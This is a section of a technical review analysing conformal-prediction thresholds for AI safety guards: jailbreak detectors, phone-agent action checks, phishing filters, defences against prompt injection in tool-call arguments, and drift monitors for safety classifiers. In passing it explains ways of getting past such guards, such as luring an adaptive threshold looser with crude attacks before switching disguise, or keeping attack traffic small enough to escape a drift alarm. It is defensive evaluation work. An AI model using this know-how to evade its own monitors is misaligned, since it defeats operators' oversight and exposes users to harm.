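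Zhang and colleagues also show that the guarantee holds with as few as 15 malicious conversations. However, for a target below 1/16 (6.25%), a sample that small requires the guard to end every conversation immediately.

### Randomly hired red-teamers and real attackers

Zhang and colleagues argue that attackers can change tactics during a conversation without breaking exchangeability, because only whole conversations have to be exchangeable, not the turns within them. If a developer draws an attacker at random from a finite pool for each conversation and asks her to do her best, the resulting conversations are exchangeable however cleverly she adapts. The researchers suggest that a developer could get such data by hiring randomly selected red teams.

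The argument is sound for a new conversation produced in the same way, but it requires a fresh draw for each conversation. If a developer hires ten teams and collects about 40 conversations from each, a conversation from an eleventh team is not exchangeable with the first 400 or so, because each team's conversations share habits and tricks.

Real attackers are also not a random sample of the people a developer could hire. Suppose 95% of the hiring pool are ordinary red-teamers who get past the guard in 3% of conversations, and 5% are experts who get past it in 43%. The average is 5%, as guaranteed. If half of real attackers are as skilled as the experts and the rest are as skilled as the ordinary red-teamers, the average rises to 23%. Hiring at random cannot prevent this, because it makes the calibration set representative only of the pool. An outside attacker may also use a technique that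 nobody in the pool knows, and guards can be much worse at detecting attacks from unseen sources.

Attackers can also learn across conversations, for instance by noticing which message ended the last one. The experiments did not include this, because the guard scored recorded conversations and the attacker never saw it intervene.

### Harmful actions by phone agents

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies a conformal threshold to AI agents that operate a phone. Before each tap, swipe or text entry, a model called the Guardian scores the risk of that action, given the screen and the user's goal. CORA executes the action if the score is at or below the threshold $\tau$. Otherwise a second model, the Diagnostician, can abort the task, ask the user to confirm or tell the agent to reconsider.

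The calibration data include both harmful and harmless actions. With $\ell = 1$ for a harmful action and $s$ for its risk score, the method guarantees

$$E\big[\ell \cdot \mathbf{1}\{s \le \tau\}\big] \le \alpha.$$

This is the joint rate, the share of all proposed actions that are harmful and get executed. Feng and colleagues say that setting $\alpha = 0.01$ ensures that on average "no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful", but that is a different rate, the harmful share of executed actions. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, and CORA executes 400, including 10 harmful ones. The joint rate is 1%, but 2.5% of autonomous actions are harmful, and the miss rate is 10%.

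In the paper's experiment on 1,075 held-out actions with a 5% budget, CORA executed 90% of the actions. The joint rate, the share of all actions that were both harmful and executed, was 2.4%, and about 2.7% of the executed actions were harmful. The two rates are close only because CORA executed most of the actions. CORA picks the least cautious threshold that passes its test, so a joint rate this far below 5% suggests either tied scores or a difference between the calibration and test actions.

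A second experiment with the same threshold and number of actions had a joint rate of 5.7%, which exceeds the budget. The paper does not explain the difference. The second experiment may also count actions that the Guardian rejected but the Diagnostician then let through. The percentages correspond to 36 more executed actions than in the first experiment and 35 more harmful ones, so if this explanation is right, nearly all the actions the Diagnostician let through were harmful. The conformal guarantee covers only the Guardian's threshold. For it to cover the whole system, the calibration loss would have to count harmful actions let through by either the Guardian or the Diagnostician.

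### Limiting false alarms on legitimate email

ConformalGuard, an email filter with a confusingly similar name to Conf-Guard, provides the opposite guarantee. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, calibrate on 2,000 legitimate emails and no malicious ones. For a new email $x$ with suspicion score $s(x)$, they compute

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}}{n+1},$$

where $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are the calibration scores. Flagging every email with $p(x) \le 0.01$ limits the false alarm rate to 1% on average. In this case, the filter flags an email if at most 19 of the 2,000 legitimate ones scored as high or higher. Stricter cutoffs on the same value can trigger stronger responses, such as automatic blocking at 0.5%.

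The test set contained 3,911 legitimate emails and 4,080 phishing or spam emails from the same public collections. The table shows the results for a 1% false alarm target.

| Scoring model | Distinct scores | False alarms | Malicious emails missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on this task | 1,176 | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 0.8% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 0.1% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o, average of three varied runs | 105 | 0.5% | 26.8% |

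Every row satisfies the guarantee, although the miss rate ranges from 0.5% to 43.6%. The two general-purpose models returned only 10 or 11 distinct scores, so the threshold had to include or exclude large groups of tied emails. For GPT-4o, no available cutoff had a false alarm rate just below 1%, so the method used one with a rate of 0.1%. Averaging three runs produced finer scores and caught many more malicious emails. Bista and colleagues would reject the single-run version for this use.

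They also compare the conformal threshold with one chosen on ordinary validation data. For Claude, the validation threshold had a false alarm rate of 4.0% on the test set, four times the target. Chance cannot explain this gap. If the true rate were 4%, a threshold that flagged at most 1% of the 1,705 legitimate validation emails would be about six standard deviations below the expected rate. More likely, the validation method flagged a whole group of emails with tied scores that it should have left unflagged. BERT has few ties, so its results give a fairer comparison, and both methods met the target there. If 2% of emails are malicious, the conformal threshold for BERT produces about 58 false alarms per 10,000 emails, compared with 83 for the validation threshold.

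If a filter is calibrated only on legitimate email, attackers can't break its false alarm guarantee by changing their emails. But if they find a wording that always gets a low score, every attack passes and the guarantee still holds. The method therefore suits controlling the workload of human reviewers, but an operator who wants to limit misuse has to calibrate on attacks.

### Sending disputed comments to moderators

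In ordinary content moderation, annotators often disagree about whether a comment is toxic. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (Villate-Castillo et al., 2025) trains one model to predict both a comment's toxicity and how much annotators would disagree about it. It uses conformal prediction to express the uncertainty in both predictions. Moderators choose the level of disagreement at which a comment goes to human review.

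This gives a principled way to find borderline comments, but coverage of the disagreement does not limit how many toxic comments get through. If a coded threat looks harmless to every annotator, the true disagreement is zero, and an interval that correctly predicts this would give moderators no reason to review the comment. For misuse detection, predicted disagreement can help decide which prompts people should review, but controlling the miss rate requires a separate threshold.

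### Separate budgets for the arguments of a tool call

AI agents act by calling tools, and each call has several arguments, such as the recipient and body of an email. Text from a web page may legitimately influence the body, but if it changes the recipient, the agent may be leaking data to an attacker. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Aggregate Risk* that a single error budget for the whole call hides such failures because it pools the few dangerous arguments with the many harmless ones.

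About 12% of arguments in the data are "targets", such as recipients and payment accounts. A 1% limit on violations across all arguments therefore allows violations in up to about 8% of targets. In one test on InjecAgent, a collection of attacks on tool-using agents, a single threshold kept the overall violation rate at 2.9% but let through every attacked target.

Their remedy is Mondrian calibration by role, with a separate threshold and budget for each type of argument, such as targets, credentials and commands. An argument's score is its similarity to untrusted text minus its similarity to the user's prompt. The guard allows an argument if its score is at or below the threshold for its role. Otherwise, it restores a trusted value if there is one, and blocks or escalates the argument if not.

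A 1% budget requires at least 99 calibration arguments of a given role. The researchers had 145 to 531 targets per model but at most 22 credentials, so they pooled credentials with targets and commands. The guarantee applies to the average over that pool, so the error rate for credentials alone could be much higher than 1%.

Within each role, the method limits the share of all arguments that an attacker changed and the guard allowed. In the tests, this share was close to the miss rate because 85% to 94% of targets were under attack. Attacks are far rarer in ordinary use, so to limit the miss rate there, an operator would need the version that Rahman and colleagues describe, which calibrates only on attacked arguments.

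On matched data from AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks, the thresholds met a 2% budget, with an average violation rate for targets of at most 0.2% for each of six models. The guard changed or blocked between 8% and 26% of benign arguments. Across models, the share of tasks that agents completed fell from 35% without a defence to 25% when the guard restored trusted values, and to 10% when it rejected flagged calls. These are estimates from recorded sessions, so they do not show whether an agent could have recovered by trying something else.

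### Results on matched data and on changed data

Most results so far come from test data chosen to resemble the calibration data. For such data, the conformal coverage theorem already guarantees the average error rate, so meeting the target mainly confirms that the researchers implemented the method correctly and kept the two datasets separate. These tests are more informative about false alarms and lost usefulness, which the theorem does not limit. When the data change, the theorem no longer applies, and the error rate can only be determined by experiment.

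The table lists tests in which researchers kept the old threshold and changed the data.

| System | Change after calibration | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conf-Guard | from ten attack strategies to three others | a range of attack success rates | met in most cases but not all |
| ConformalGuard with BERT | from Enron email to SpamAssassin email | 1% false alarms | 2.1% |
| ConformalGuard with GPT-4o | from SpamAssassin email to Enron email | 1% false alarms | 1.7% |
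| ConformalGuard with Claude | in either direction | 1% false alarms | 0.6% and 0.8% |
| Role-specific thresholds | from three groups of tools to a fourth | 2% violations among targets | at most 1.5% |

The email result for BERT is the clearest failure. About 17 of 801 legitimate emails triggered a false alarm, compared with the 8 expected at a 1% rate. No attacker was involved, and both collections consist of ordinary legitimate email. A change in format was enough to double the error rate, as the Enron messages contain only body text while the SpamAssassin messages include full technical headers.

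Conf-Guard tests a milder shift than a change of attackers would cause, because the same language model wrote the calibration and test conversations and the ten calibration strategies included other gradual attacks. The guarantee still failed for some classifiers, including Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier from Meta. Conf-Guard's results with the other classifiers are encouraging, but they do not show how it would perform against people outside the red-team pool.

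Feng and colleagues calibrated CORA on automatically generated tasks and also tested it on 150 human-written harmful tasks. CORA executed a harmful action in 4.4% of all steps, and 5.3% of the steps it executed were harmful. If the budget was 5%, as in the earlier experiments, CORA met it only on the first measure. Meeting it on that measure was not hard, since five of the seven comparison systems also stayed below 5% without a conformal threshold. One of them, GPT-5, executed a harmful action in 0.4% of all steps, but it executed only 37.5% of steps.

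CORA's false alarm rate varied even more than its harm rate. On 150 benign tasks written in the same way, the Diagnostician intervened in 0.4% of steps. On MobileRisk, an outside benchmark, CORA flagged 76% of risky cases but also 54% of safe ones. The paper reports F1 scores there of 66.4 for CORA and 19.1 for a phone-agent model acting as a critic, but the scores are not comparable because the published rates fit different test sets, with 102 risky and 102 safe cases for CORA and 7 risky and 123 safe cases for the critic.

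The role-specific thresholds have the best record on changed data. Rahman and colleagues held out each of AgentDojo's four groups of tools in turn for six models, and the frozen thresholds met the 2% budget in all 24 cases. The researchers call this observed compliance and reserve the word "certificate" for data that match the calibration set or for recalibrated thresholds. The guard also changed or blocked 42% of benign arguments. Caution alone does not explain the result, because a single conformal threshold for all arguments affected 39% of benign arguments but met the budget in only 12 cases. Separate thresholds without the conformal correction affected 33% and met the budget in 19 cases.

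In another set of eight shifts, to new models or new attacks, separate thresholds for each role met the budget every time, with or without the conformal correction, so the improvement came from treating roles separately. It probably also helped that violations on matched data were at most 0.2%, well below 2%. When the researchers recalibrated on data from the new conditions, thresholds with the conformal correction met the budget slightly less often, 97.5% of the time, even though only the recalibrated thresholds have a guarantee. Recalibration removes extra margin, and the guarantee holds only on average, so some calibration sets can produce a threshold that exceeds the budget.

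The hardest change was an attack whose text no longer appeared word for word in the argument. The guard's score relies on overlapping text, so it became worse than random guessing at identifying attacked targets. With a single threshold frozen before the change, violations rose to 4.8% on average and 60% in the worst case. Rahman and colleagues report results for role-specific thresholds only after recalibration on the new attacks. Violations then fell to 0.04%, but the guard changed or blocked 84% of benign arguments.

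## Experiments on restoring coverage without new labels

Collecting labelled examples of a new attack takes time, and the old threshold stays in force until the operator has them. Unlabelled traffic is available immediately, so an operator might use it to detect the shift and correct the threshold sooner. Leong (2026) tested both steps on four classifiers in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*. The shift alarm eventually fired in every test, sometimes too early, but the correction made a large difference for only one classifier.

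Two of the classifiers, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, have 86 million parameters each, and Leong trained them further on public safety data. The other two, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, have 8 and 9 billion parameters, and Leong used them unchanged.

### An alarm based on scores

The monitor uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

$$D = \sup_x \big|F_{\text{recent}}(x) - F_{\text{ref}}(x)\big|.$$

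$F_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the share of reference prompts with a harm score of at most $x$, and $F_{\text{recent}}(x)$ is the same share among the latest 100 or 200 prompts. If 95% of reference prompts score at most 0.5 but only 65% of recent ones do, $D$ is at least 0.3. To choose the alarm level, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams of benign prompts, recorded the largest $D$ in each and took the 97th percentile of those values.

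Each test stream had 500 benign prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. The five kinds of shift were paraphrases of harmful prompts, prompts rewritten in Singlish (a Singaporean form of English), harmful passages embedded in long harmless texts, public jailbreak prompts, and harmful prompts with a suffix optimised by an automated search to fool DeBERTa. Combining four classifiers, five shifts, 20 random seeds and two window lengths gave 800 runs.

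A run counted as a success only if the alarm fired after the shift began and a paired stream of benign prompts triggered no alarm. Both conditions held in 694 runs (86.8%). The other 106 failed because of false alarms rather than missed shifts. The alarm fired before the shift in 68 of them and on the paired benign stream in 45, with 7 runs counted in both groups. With a window of 100 prompts, successful alarms came an average of 39.7 prompts after the shift.

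This test was easy because the traffic changed all at once from entirely benign to mostly harmful. A working classifier gives harmful prompts higher scores, so the alarm is partly evidence that the classifier still works. Leong acknowledges that the test detects a constructed change in scores rather than a loss of accuracy. An attack that scores the same as benign traffic would not change $D$.

Real attacks are also more diluted by ordinary traffic. Replacing a share $m$ of the traffic can move $F_{\text{recent}}$ by at most $m$, apart from sampling noise. For Llama Guard with a window of 200, the alarm level was about 0.16, so an attack that made up 5% of traffic would usually go unnoticed. In a simulation based on DeBERTa's scores, at least 20% of traffic had to shift before the KS monitor detected the change in 80% of streams. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, needed only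 4%, but took about 930 prompts to detect the shift. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) also warns that measures of overall change may miss shifts confined to particular kinds of harm.

Varied but harmless traffic can cause false alarms. Leong mixed benign prompts from five sources, including code, creative writing and multi-turn conversations, and scored them with DeBERTa. The KS monitor's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, mainly because of the creative writing. Resetting the alarm level on a representative sample of the mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%. CUSUM's false alarm rate on this traffic rose to about 100% in one run but stayed near 6.6% in another, and Leong did not resolve the difference.

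### Coverage before and after reweighting

After an alarm, Leong's system estimates density ratios from embeddings, the lists of numbers a classifier uses to represent prompts. It takes the odds from a logistic regression that distinguishes old prompts from new ones, limits the resulting weights to between 0.1 and 10, and recomputes the threshold for 90% coverage.

The table shows coverage for three of the shifts. Each arrow goes from the old threshold to the reweighted one.

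| Classifier | Before the shift | Paraphrases | Public jailbreaks | Optimised suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 39.5% → 78.5% | 82.5% → 98.5% | 58.5% → 60.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 36.5% → 37% | 79% → 81% | 90% → 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 17.5% → 19% | 54% → 56% | 63% → 73% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19% → 19.5% | 69% → 76.5% | 47% → 53% |

Coverage was below 90% in 11 of the 12 cases before reweighting and in 10 afterwards. DeBERTa's coverage of paraphrases nearly doubled but did not reach the target, and Llama Guard's stayed below 20%.

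These percentages are hard to translate into missed attacks because all the calibration prompts were benign, and Leong labelled all the shifted prompts harmful. The first column therefore shows how often the prediction sets for benign prompts contained "benign", while the other columns show how often the sets for harmful prompts contained "harmful". Some of the drop might have appeared even if harmful prompts had not changed.

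Calibrating on benign prompts can also give harmful prompts empty prediction sets. Suppose 90% of the benign calibration prompts have harm scores of at most 0.05. The conformal cutoff is then about 0.05, so a set contains "benign" only if the harm score is at most 0.05, and "harmful" only if it is at least 0.95. A harmful prompt that scores 0.8 gets an empty set. This counts as a coverage failure, but Leong's system abstains on empty sets instead of letting the prompt pass. Llama Guard's 19% coverage on paraphrased attacks therefore does not mean that it would let 81% of them through.

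For the same reason, higher coverage does not necessarily mean better decisions. If reweighting raised the cutoff from 0.05 to 0.9, the prompt that scores 0.8 would get both labels instead of none. The set would then include the correct label, but the system abstains on two-label sets as well as empty ones, so nothing would change for the user. Leong did not measure set sizes or abstention rates, so DeBERTa's 39-point gain could come from correctly identifying many more attacks or mostly from replacing empty sets with two-label sets.

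GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and a manual check of 50 found that between 14% and 20% were refusals to paraphrase. These refusals still have the harmful label in the test, so a classifier that correctly recognised them as harmless would lose coverage. This can explain only a small part of Llama Guard's result.

### Why the weights collapsed

Reweighting had almost no effect for three of the classifiers because the logistic regression separated old prompts from new ones too well. Llama Guard represents each prompt by 4,096 numbers, and the calibration set had only 300 prompts. When there are many more numbers than examples, a linear rule can usually separate any two groups perfectly, even groups chosen at random.

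When calibration prompts are perfectly separated from new ones, each calibration prompt's estimated probability of being new is close to zero, and so is its estimated density ratio. The system then raises every ratio to the minimum weight of 0.1. Because the weights are all equal, reweighting does not change the distribution of the calibration scores.

Leong's system still raises the cutoff slightly because it gives the new prompt a fixed weight of 1, ten times that of each calibration prompt. The total weight is 300 × 0.1 + 1 = 31, and 90% of that is 27.9, so the cutoff is the 279th lowest calibration score. Without weights, it would be the 271st. This increase is unrelated to how the traffic changed, but it probably explains part of the small gains in the table.

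The usual diagnostic, effective sample size, did not reveal the problem. A low value normally indicates a problem, but here it was 300 out of 300, the best possible value, because all the weights were equal. An operator should therefore also check how many weights have hit a limit.

The original method of Tibshirani and colleagues would have made the failure obvious. It weights the new prompt by its own density ratio, which would be at the upper limit of 10 after a perfect separation. The new prompt would then have 10/(30 + 10), or 25%, of the total weight. Since this is more than the 10% error allowance, the method would return both labels for every such prompt. These results would be useless for sorting prompts, but they would show the operator that the calibration set no longer applied.

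To test whether the number of dimensions caused the collapse, Leong randomly split benign prompts into 300 "old" and 200 "new" ones. With Text-Moderation's 768-dimensional embeddings, the logistic regression separated its own training examples with 94% accuracy but did no better than chance on held-out ones. Although there was no shift, 30% of the weights hit the floor. None did with DeBERTa's embeddings, which also have 768 dimensions, so high dimension is not enough to cause a collapse. Leong suspects that Text-Moderation's earlier training on nine content categories made its embeddings easier to separate, but has not tested this. The control did not include the two large classifiers.

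The design of the main experiment probably contributed too. The old prompts were all benign and the new ones nearly all harmful, and safety classifiers learn embeddings that distinguish these two groups. To the extent that the groups really are separate, the true density ratios at the calibration prompts are close to zero, so a better estimator would not help and the operator would need harmful calibration prompts.

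DeBERTa's weights collapsed only partly. On paraphrases, the effective sample size was 46 and reweighting raised coverage by 39 percentage points. On jailbreaks, the effective sample size was 88 and coverage rose by 16 points. On optimised suffixes, 93% of the weights were at their lower limit and coverage rose by only 2 points.

### Reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions

To restore coverage, Leong compressed the embeddings with principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the original dimensions with fewer combinations of them that preserve as much variation as possible. Reduced to 32 dimensions, the embeddings kept 82% to 91% of their variance, but the logistic regression could no longer perfectly separate old data from new. On public jailbreaks, Llama Guard's coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% and ShieldGemma's from 69% to 89.5%.

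ShieldGemma's gain of 20.5 points is measured from the old threshold. The collapsed weights had already reached 76.5% coverage in the main experiment, so the reduction itself seems to account for about 13 of those points. For Llama Guard, nearly the whole gain came from the reduction.

The repair works only with few enough dimensions. ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again at 64 dimensions, and Llama Guard's at 128. An operator could detect such a collapse without labels by looking at the weights, but would need labels to confirm that the resulting coverage was right.

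Leong measured coverage with the repair for both large classifiers only on the jailbreak shift. On paraphrases, where both had coverage below 20%, the reduction lowered the effective sample size to about 30, so the weights were no longer equal. Because of its set-up, however, that check could not show whether coverage recovered. The repaired threshold for Llama Guard also rests on an effective sample of only 20 prompts. Even with correct weights, coverage based on 20 prompts would typically vary by about six percentage points between calibration sets.

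Leong describes the reweighting as a heuristic without a coverage guarantee. The fixed weight for the new prompt would by itself rule out the standard proof, and the all-benign calibration set violates the proof's main assumption. Benign prompts that resemble jailbreaks probably have higher harm scores than other benign prompts, so giving them more weight raises the cutoff and adds labels to the sets. Nothing ensures that the cutoff rises by the right amount, and with a different mix of benign prompts, the same reweighting might have produced coverage well above or below 90%.

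Discarding dimensions need not do harm, however. Pournaderi tested density ratios from a kernel method on simulated five-dimensional data. The estimates were poor, with a total variation distance of 0.19 between the assumed and true deployment distributions. But the error was only 0.3 percentage points when measured on the scores, because most of it lay in directions that did not affect them. However, the largest weight was 36, which made a high-confidence guarantee impossible at a 90% target. In *Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression*, Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) learn a threshold that varies with the input, without estimating the density ratio directly. They report better results than existing methods on high-dimensional tasks, including image classification, but their method also assumes covariate shift.

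### Reweighting across exam subjects

A related method worked better on a different task, answering multiple-choice questions. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) calibrated language models on questions from one subject and tested them on another. They used 16 open models, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and 17 subjects from the MMLU benchmark, which form 272 ordered pairs. Each question had six answer options, and the target was 90% coverage.

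The method also weights calibration examples by density ratios estimated from embeddings, which here come from a small general-purpose language model. It gives each new question the largest weight in the calibration set rather than the question's own density ratio, so that one extreme ratio cannot force the method to return every answer.

This choice keeps some protection against a calibration set that has little in common with the new questions. Lin and colleagues prove that, for an effective sample size of $n_{\text{eff}}$, the new question's share of the total weight lies between

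$$\frac{1}{n_{\text{eff}}+1} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}+1}.$$

At a 90% target, the method returns all six answers if this share exceeds 10%. This always happens when the effective sample size is below 9 and never when it is above 81. But this safeguard would not have detected Leong's collapse. If every weight sits at the same floor, the weights are all equal, and the method returns the ordinary conformal threshold.

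With the ordinary threshold, every model had some subject pairs well below 90% coverage, and several models fell short on more than half of their pairs. Reweighting raised the median coverage of all 16 models, made large shortfalls less common, and modestly increased average set sizes. The results were similar with three embedding models and three ways of estimating the ratios, including logistic regression.

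Lin and colleagues argue that the method adapts to the shift rather than merely enlarging every set, because coverage improved most where the ordinary threshold had failed worst. But enlarging every set would also tend to help most where coverage was low, since a pair that already has 98% coverage can gain at most two points. Their main comparison is with the ordinary threshold at a 90% target. A better test would use a stricter target, chosen so that the ordinary threshold gives the same average set size as the method.

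The conditions were also much more favourable than in Leong's experiment. The main embeddings had 384 dimensions, and each subject had nearly 600 questions on average. More importantly, the calibration set included every kind of correct answer, a change of subject does not affect which answer is right, and nobody was writing questions to make the models fail. The closest equivalent for a guard would be a change in the topics users ask about, with harmful examples already in the calibration set.

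The method's coverage bound extends the result of Barber and colleagues for fixed weights to weights estimated from the questions. The possible loss of coverage depends on how differently the model scores old and new questions, and measuring that difference requires labels. An operator could therefore use the bound to understand when reweighting should work, but not to certify a particular threshold.

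### Pseudo-labels on corrupted images

Pseudo-calibration uses the classifier's own predictions as labels and needs no density ratios. Siahkali and colleagues tested it on the image datasets MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They altered the images' appearance, added random noise of increasing strength and aimed for 80% coverage.

In source-tuned pseudo-calibration, they replace the classifier's prediction with a random label when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold, which they set using labelled examples from before the shift. They also tested ECP. Correia and Louizos explain that it rescales scores using the entropy of the classifier's predictions on new inputs, a measure of how spread out those predictions are. Each cell below gives coverage and the average number of labels per set. The last column uses true labels from the new images, which are unavailable to the other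 methods.

| Images and noise strength | Old threshold | Simple pseudo-labels | Source-tuned | ECP | True new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.7 | 72%, 0.73 | 78%, 0.80 | 90%, 0.97 | 99%, 2.01 | 80%, 0.81 |
| MNIST, 2.0 | 24%, 0.41 | 33%, 0.80 | 53%, 2.27 | 62%, 3.11 | 80%, 5.52 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.3 | 76%, 0.91 | 70%, 0.79 | 90%, 1.46 | 77%, 0.95 | 80%, 1.02 |
| CIFAR-10, 1.5 | 30%, 0.83 | 29%, 0.79 | 78%, 4.84 | 39%, 1.24 | 80%, 5.06 |
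| CIFAR-100, 0.3 | 75%, 4.52 | 42%, 0.80 | 93%, 15.23 | 95%, 17.30 | 80%, 5.76 |
| CIFAR-100, 0.7 | 56%, 5.01 | 26%, 0.81 | 86%, 24.56 | 84%, 20.47 | 80%, 17.05 |

Simple pseudo-labels helped on MNIST but did worse than keeping the old threshold on both CIFAR datasets. The drop was largest on CIFAR-100, where coverage under mild noise fell from 75% to 42%. The classifier was often wrong there, and a prediction set with at most one label misses the true label whenever the classifier's top prediction is wrong.

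Source-tuned pseudo-labels recovered much more coverage but gave little control over the result, which ranged from 53% to 93% against the same 80% target. Under mild noise on CIFAR-100, the sets were 2.6 times as large as necessary, while under strong noise on MNIST they were less than half the necessary size. Siahkali and colleagues note that their method and the method that uses true labels share the same score, so they produce sets of nearly the same size whenever their coverage matches. The error therefore comes entirely from where their method sets the threshold, and an operator without new labels would not know whether to raise or lower it.

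Another method, WQLCP, adjusts scores using how poorly a separate network reconstructs each image. It was the only method without new labels that met the target at every reported noise level on all three datasets. On MNIST, however, its sets contained an average of 8.2 to 8.9 of the 10 possible digits. Including each digit with 80% probability, regardless of the image, would also meet the target, with an average of 8 digits per set.

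Even with true labels, the sets became large under strong noise, averaging 5.5 digits on MNIST. The noise had removed much of the information the classifier needed, and no threshold can restore it. For a guard with two labels, a comparable loss would send a large share of benign traffic to review.

### Deciding whether reweighting is appropriate

Reweighting requires that the new inputs overlap with the calibration data and that the labelling rule has not changed, so a monitor would be more useful if it could detect whether these conditions hold. In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) propose a method that adapts to mild covariate shift by reweighting and raises an alarm if the labelling rule changes or the new inputs fall outside the range of the calibration data. Leong's system, by contrast, reweights after every alarm, even when old and new prompts hardly overlap.

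*Available Guardrails* (2026) compares different kinds of shift for systems that answer only when confident enough. It uses CLINC, a collection of virtual assistant requests, some of which are out of scope. When out-of-scope requests rose to 30% of traffic, the share of answers that were correct fell to 75.3%. Reweighting with the exact class proportions raised it to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests.

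When the correct outcomes changed but the requests did not, reweighting could not help. Recalibrating with fresh labels restored precision to 91.3% after a 5% change, but the system answered roughly half as many requests. After a 10% change, the recalibrated system answered nothing. Monitoring was too slow to protect earlier users, since it detected a 2.5% change within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time.

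## Experiments on adjusting the threshold from feedback

An operator who later learns which attacks got through can adjust the threshold after each one, instead of correcting it from unlabelled traffic. Gibbs and Candès introduced the standard method, adaptive conformal inference (ACI), in 2021. It brings the average error rate close to a target over a long enough period, however the data change. But it does not limit the error rate at any given time, and it needs labels that the operator of a misuse classifier often lacks.

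### The update and its guarantee

ACI replaces the fixed target $\alpha$ with a working error level $\alpha_t$. Suppose the operator applies it to attacks only. When attack $t$ arrives, the guard uses the threshold that would miss a share $\alpha_t$ of the calibration attacks. The operator then records $\text{err}_t = 1$ if the attack got through and 0 if the guard stopped it, and sets

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

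where $\gamma$ is the step size. With a 5% target and a step size of 0.01, one miss lowers the working level by 0.0095 and each attack that the guard stops raises it by 0.0005. One miss therefore cancels out 19 successes, so the level stays steady on average only if the guard misses one attack in 20.

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *PromptShift-CRC*, restate the proof, which makes no assumption about the data. If the level falls below zero, the guard blocks everything, so it misses nothing and the level rises again. If the level goes above one, the guard passes everything, so every attack is a miss and the level falls. The level therefore always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Adding up the first $T$ updates gives

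$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha = \frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}}{T\gamma}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t-\alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

If the level starts at the 5% target, the right-hand side is $96/T$, which shrinks slowly when attacks are rare.

| Labelled attacks | Highest average miss rate that the bound allows | Prompts screened if 1 in 1,000 is an attack |
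|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 14.6% | 1 million |
| 10,000 | 6.0% | 10 million |
| 100,000 | 5.1% | 100 million |

A larger step tightens the bound but makes the guard erratic. With a step of 0.1, the bound after 1,000 attacks is about 6%. But a single miss lowers the level from 5% to −4.5%, and the guard then blocks every prompt until it has stopped about ten more attacks, which takes about 10,000 prompts if one in 1,000 is an attack.

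The bound also applies to miss rates below the 5% target. If a guard stops every attack, its working level keeps rising and its threshold keeps loosening until some attacks get through. ACI therefore steers the miss rate towards 5% even when the guard could miss fewer attacks with little downside.

### Long-run average and the next attack

An attacker could exploit this loosening by first sending 500 crude attacks that the guard stops easily. With a step of 0.01, the working level climbs from 5% to 30%, so the threshold would now miss 30% of the calibration attacks. The attacker then switches to a better disguise. In the worst case, the next 32 attacks all get through before the level falls below zero and the guard blocks everything. The miss rate over all 532 attacks is still only 6%.

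The same sum over a shorter window shows how far the local miss rate can depart from the target. Over $K$ consecutive attacks, the miss rate exceeds the target by the fall in the working level divided by $K\gamma$. A fall from 30% to zero over 50 attacks corresponds to a miss rate of 65%. This identity holds for any scores and calibration data, although good ones make such large falls less likely.

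### Missing, late and selective labels

Applying ACI to attacks requires the operator to identify every attack, including those the guard blocked. But the operator may never notice some attacks that passed, and reviewers may never judge most of the blocked ones. These two gaps bias the update in opposite directions.

Suppose reviewers judge every blocked prompt, but the operator notices only a fifth of the attacks that get through. ACI brings the recorded miss rate to 5%, but the true rate is about 21%. Of 1,000 attacks, the guard stops 792 and misses 208, and the operator records only 42 of those misses.

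Now suppose users report every miss, but reviewers judge only a tenth of blocked prompts. The recorded rate is again 5%, but the true rate is about 0.5%, and the guard probably blocks far more benign prompts than necessary. If nobody judges blocked prompts, every label is a miss, so the level keeps falling until the guard blocks everything.

The operator can avoid judging blocked prompts by limiting the joint rate instead, because a blocked prompt then does not count as an error, whether or not it was harmful. But the operator still has to notice the attacks that pass, and the joint rate alone does not determine the miss rate.

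Late labels can also cause a long shutdown. Suppose labels arrive 200 attacks late, and a new disguise gets all 200 attacks past the guard. When the labels arrive, they lower the working level from 5% to −185%. The guard then blocks every prompt until the operator has recorded 3,700 stopped attacks, which could take millions of prompts. Resetting the level to zero would end the shutdown sooner, but the guard would never make up for the 200 misses, so the guarantee on the average miss rate would no longer hold.

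The experiments from 2026 mostly avoid these problems because a benchmark answer or a second classifier supplies each label immediately. Two concern toxic text, which is closer to harm detection than the question answering and information extraction in the others. None tests a guard on people who respond to its decisions.

### Adding similarity weights to the update

PromptShift-CRC combines ACI's update with weights on past prompts. It gives more weight to past prompts that resemble the current one, and relies on the most recent prompts when the current prompt is unfamiliar. The long-run bound is the same for any weights, so Opoku and Banahene compared methods by their error rates just after a shift.

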